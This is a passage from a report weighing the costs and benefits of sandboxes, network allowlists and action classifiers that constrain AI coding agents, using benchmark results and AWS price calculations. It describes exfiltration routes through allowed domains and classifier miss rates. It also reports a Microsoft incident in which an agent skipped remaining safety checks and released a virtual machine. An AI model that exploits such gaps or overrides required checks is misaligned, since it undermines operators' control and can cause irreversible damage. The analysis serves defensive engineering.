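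Clearer refusals might reduce this loss. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person. Davidovich and colleagues did not test messages like these.

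### Predicting which tasks will suffer

Terminal-Bench includes a reference solution for each task, a set of commands known to complete it. Davidovich and colleagues replayed these solutions under the strict policy. If a solution failed, they tried to write another that complied with the policy.

| Reference solution under the strict policy | Tasks | Solved, unrestricted | Solved, strict | Average cost multiplier |
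|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 |
| Fails, but a permitted solution exists | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | **2.59** |

A reference solution predicts the effect because it usually does the job the ordinary way, which an agent is also likely to try. If that way still works, the agent seldom tries anything the policy forbids. Only 14% of runs in the group of 50 tasks included a refused action, compared with 52% in the group of 32. Both groups had similar success rates without restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

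Costs in the group of 32 were 1.75 times the unrestricted level under the non-root policy and 2.59 times under the strict policy. The network and file limits therefore raised costs substantially, even though they prevented few additional solutions.

The lender could use the same check before it enforces a rule. It could collect the commands from past coding tasks that ended well, replay them under the draft rule and see which ones fail. Testing agents only on the affected tasks would also save money. Detecting a fall of 15.8 points, as in the group of 32, takes about 150 runs under each policy. Detecting the 7.4-point fall across all 82 tasks takes about 600. (Both figures assume independent runs, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.)

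### How far the results apply

Boundary-Bench is a single benchmark of command-line work, so it provides little evidence about agents like the lender's support agent, which uses a few fixed operations. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models are also unreliable.

The benchmark may overstate the performance loss for an organisation that prepares its sandboxes well. Davidovich and colleagues did not fit the allowlist to the tasks, and 21 of the 30 domains used in the reference solutions were not on it. A company could add the sites its work requires or install common packages in advance. Two automatic checkers also rejected some valid work, which adds about one point to the average loss across all 89 tasks.

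However, an allowlist that seriously limits exfiltration could hinder agents more. The benchmark's list includes `github.com` and `*.amazonaws.com`, both of which let an agent reach accounts that outsiders control. Two of the permitted solutions downloaded files from other organisations' S3 storage, and a list that named only the company's own buckets would have blocked those downloads.

None of these results show how many leaks the strict policy would prevent, so they can't settle whether it is worth the money.

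### What the infrastructure costs

Suppose the lender runs its agents on AWS in Virginia. For reliability, it uses two availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. In a 30-day month, 1,000 GB of traffic passes through its firewall and another 1,000 GB goes to AWS services through private endpoints.

| Item | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall endpoints | 2 × $0.395 × 720 hours | $568.80 |
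| Firewall traffic | 1,000 GB × $0.065 | $65.00 |
| Decryption and inspection | 2 × $0.489 × 720 hours | $704.16 |
| Private endpoints for ten AWS services | 10 × 2 × $0.01 × 720 hours | $144.00 |
| Private endpoint traffic | 1,000 GB × $0.01 | $10.00 |
| CloudTrail records of 50 million data events | 500 × $0.10 | $50.00 |
| Firewall logs | 100 GB × $0.50 | $50.00 |
| **Total** | | **$1,591.96** |

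That comes to about $19,100 a year. The firewall and inspection rates come from AWS's Network Firewall price list, the endpoint rates from its PrivateLink list and the CloudTrail rate from its CloudTrail list. The inspection rate is for Ireland, and Sydney's rate would add about $320 a month. The firewall-log rate is the starting price that AWS (2025) announced for Lambda logs in Virginia. The total leaves out storage, log searches, backups and ordinary charges for sending data to the internet.

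Inspection makes up 44% of the bill, and without it the total falls to about $888. But the proxy could then no longer distinguish the lender's own account at an approved site from an outsider's. In February, AWS (2026) removed the extra charge for each gigabyte inspected, so the additional cost of inspection now depends on hours of use rather than traffic.

Savings on NAT gateways, which private networks often use to reach the internet, offset part of the firewall bill. AWS waives its standard charges for gateways deployed alongside the firewall, and the lender would otherwise pay $109.80 a month for two of them. Extra networks can also share the firewall. Connecting one in both availability zones costs $227.52 a month, compared with $568.80 for a separate pair of firewall endpoints.

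Logging costs can grow quickly with busy agents, since a billion data events would cost $1,000. AWS lets customers log only the refused calls at a private endpoint (AWS, 2025), and its firewall alert logs cover only dropped or flagged traffic. These options are cheaper but can miss data that leaves by an allowed route, as in the Claude Cowork case. The lender should keep full logs for traffic to and from the crown jewels and could use the cheaper logs elsewhere.

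AWS doesn't charge separately for SCPs or RCPs, yet Datadog found perimeter rules in SCPs at only 2.3% of organisations. The main obstacle is therefore probably the work involved.

At 10,000 solved tasks a month, the lender's infrastructure would cost about 16 cents per task. Based on Boundary-Bench's figures, the strict policy would add another 11 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna or $1.22 with Grok 4.5. Lost work could cost more than either. The 12 agents lost about 14 points on average, so if an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a month, engineers might have to finish 140 more. At an hour each, that would take one person most of a month.

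### Staff time and waiting

People also have to maintain the rules. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, but it doesn't say how many hours this takes.

Anthropic says it originally ran the whole Claude Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The isolation also prevents customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

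These are one vendor's experiences with its own products. To measure the effect on its own work, the lender should record the hours spent on rule changes, the number of exception requests, how long people wait for an answer and whether work stops during the wait. If engineers make ten requests a month and each one holds up half a day of work, the lender loses five working days a month. If eight of those requests are for packages from the same site, adding the packages to the lender's private store could recover four of those days.

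### Whether hard boundaries buy autonomy

All these drawbacks are relative to an unrestricted agent. Many organisations would not run an agent without controls, so the realistic alternative may be an agent that needs a person's approval before every risky action. A hard boundary could save time by making some of those approvals unnecessary.

Microsoft argues that if Azure SRE Agent needed approval for every meaningful action, a person would still be operating the system one click at a time. Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. The agent's network boundary makes reading without approval safer because it leaves the agent fewer ways to send the data out.

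The design still requires approvals for changes, however. Microsoft is building a separate check that would let low-risk changes proceed automatically, but calls this the least settled part of the design. It gives no figure for the time or approvals saved.

A guardrail on data movement can justify fewer approvals for actions whose main risk is a leak, but not for every action that could cause damage. In one of Microsoft's incidents, an agent had instructions to shut down and release virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent should have stopped. Instead, it relied on its memory of a similar case and released the machine. A guardrail on data movement would not have helped, because no data moved.

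Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox lets the agent run commands without asking as long as they stay within set limits on files and network connections.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction or how many developers it included. Its May 2026 account of containment repeats the figure without new evidence. The time saved also isn't directly proportional to the reduction in prompts, since a prompt may take a second or interrupt an hour of work.

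There is better evidence that frequent approvals are a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the result suggests that an organisation loses little protection by replacing routine approvals with a boundary that works.

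A classifier can also replace approvals. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the auto mode classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented exfiltration attempts. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, although the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways. Anthropic recommends using the classifier inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

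All of these approval figures come from a company that sells the agent. The lender could check the claim by tracking prompts, time spent on approvals and completed tasks for a few weeks before and after it introduces a sandbox.

### Deciding whether a deny is worth its cost

It is hard to estimate the chance that a particular leak will happen next year. It is easier to work out how likely the leak would have to be for a rule to pay for itself:

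**Break-even probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ (loss from one leak × share of such leaks that the rule would stop)**

Suppose the lender is considering an allowlist for its coding agent, which would restrict the flow from A to O. Apart from the infrastructure total, these amounts are invented:

| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $1,592 |
| 30 more failed tasks, at one hour of an engineer's time each | $3,000 |
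| Extra model use | $150 |
| Ten hours of rule maintenance | $1,000 |
| Twenty hours of approvals no longer needed | −$2,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,742** |

The rule costs $44,904 a year. If a leak of source code would cost $2 million and the rule would stop 60% of such leaks, the rule is worth its cost if the lender thinks the chance of a leak is above about 3.7% a year. Without the saving on approvals, that threshold would be 5.7%, so the lender should measure the saving instead of assuming it.

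A cheaper version of the same rule may change the answer. If a private package store cost $500 a month and prevented 20 of the 30 failed tasks, the yearly cost would fall to $26,904 and the break-even probability to about 2.2%.

The lender can apply the method in this order:

1. Name the movement that the rule forbids and estimate the harm it could cause.
2. Test whether the rule stops that movement. If it doesn't, the rule has no benefit at any price.
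3. Replay past solutions to find the tasks that the rule would affect or make impossible.
4. Run agents on the affected tasks with and without the rule, and record success, cost and time.
5. Look for a cheaper way to get the same protection, such as preinstalled packages, clearer refusals or a narrower allowed flow.
6. Calculate the break-even probability with both a low and a high estimate of the loss.
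7. Record the decision, its owner and a date for repeating the measurements.

The cost of a rule should include only what that rule adds. If the lender already has a firewall for its coding agent, the cost of a second rule on the same firewall should not include the full infrastructure bill. A rule's benefit also depends on how well the other routes for data to leave are controlled. An allowlist might stop 60% of leaks when the tool gateway controls messages properly, but far fewer when the agent can email anyone.

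Some deny rules cost so little that they hardly need a break-even calculation. The lender has no legitimate reason to copy identity documents directly from C to O. If a rule against this costs $5,000 a year and would stop half of the leaks that could each cost $20 million, it breaks even when the chance of such a leak is 0.05% a year. The ban on moving data from P to D is harder to judge because it stops engineers from using real applications to reproduce faults. The lender should compare the time engineers lose with the cost of making better test data before it considers opening that flow.

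The formula is less useful for a loss that the company could not survive, because a small error in a guessed probability could justify a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. For data whose loss would be that serious, the lender should keep the deny rule and use the cost figures to choose how to do the work that needs the data, such as through a broker or by running the computation inside the protected environment.
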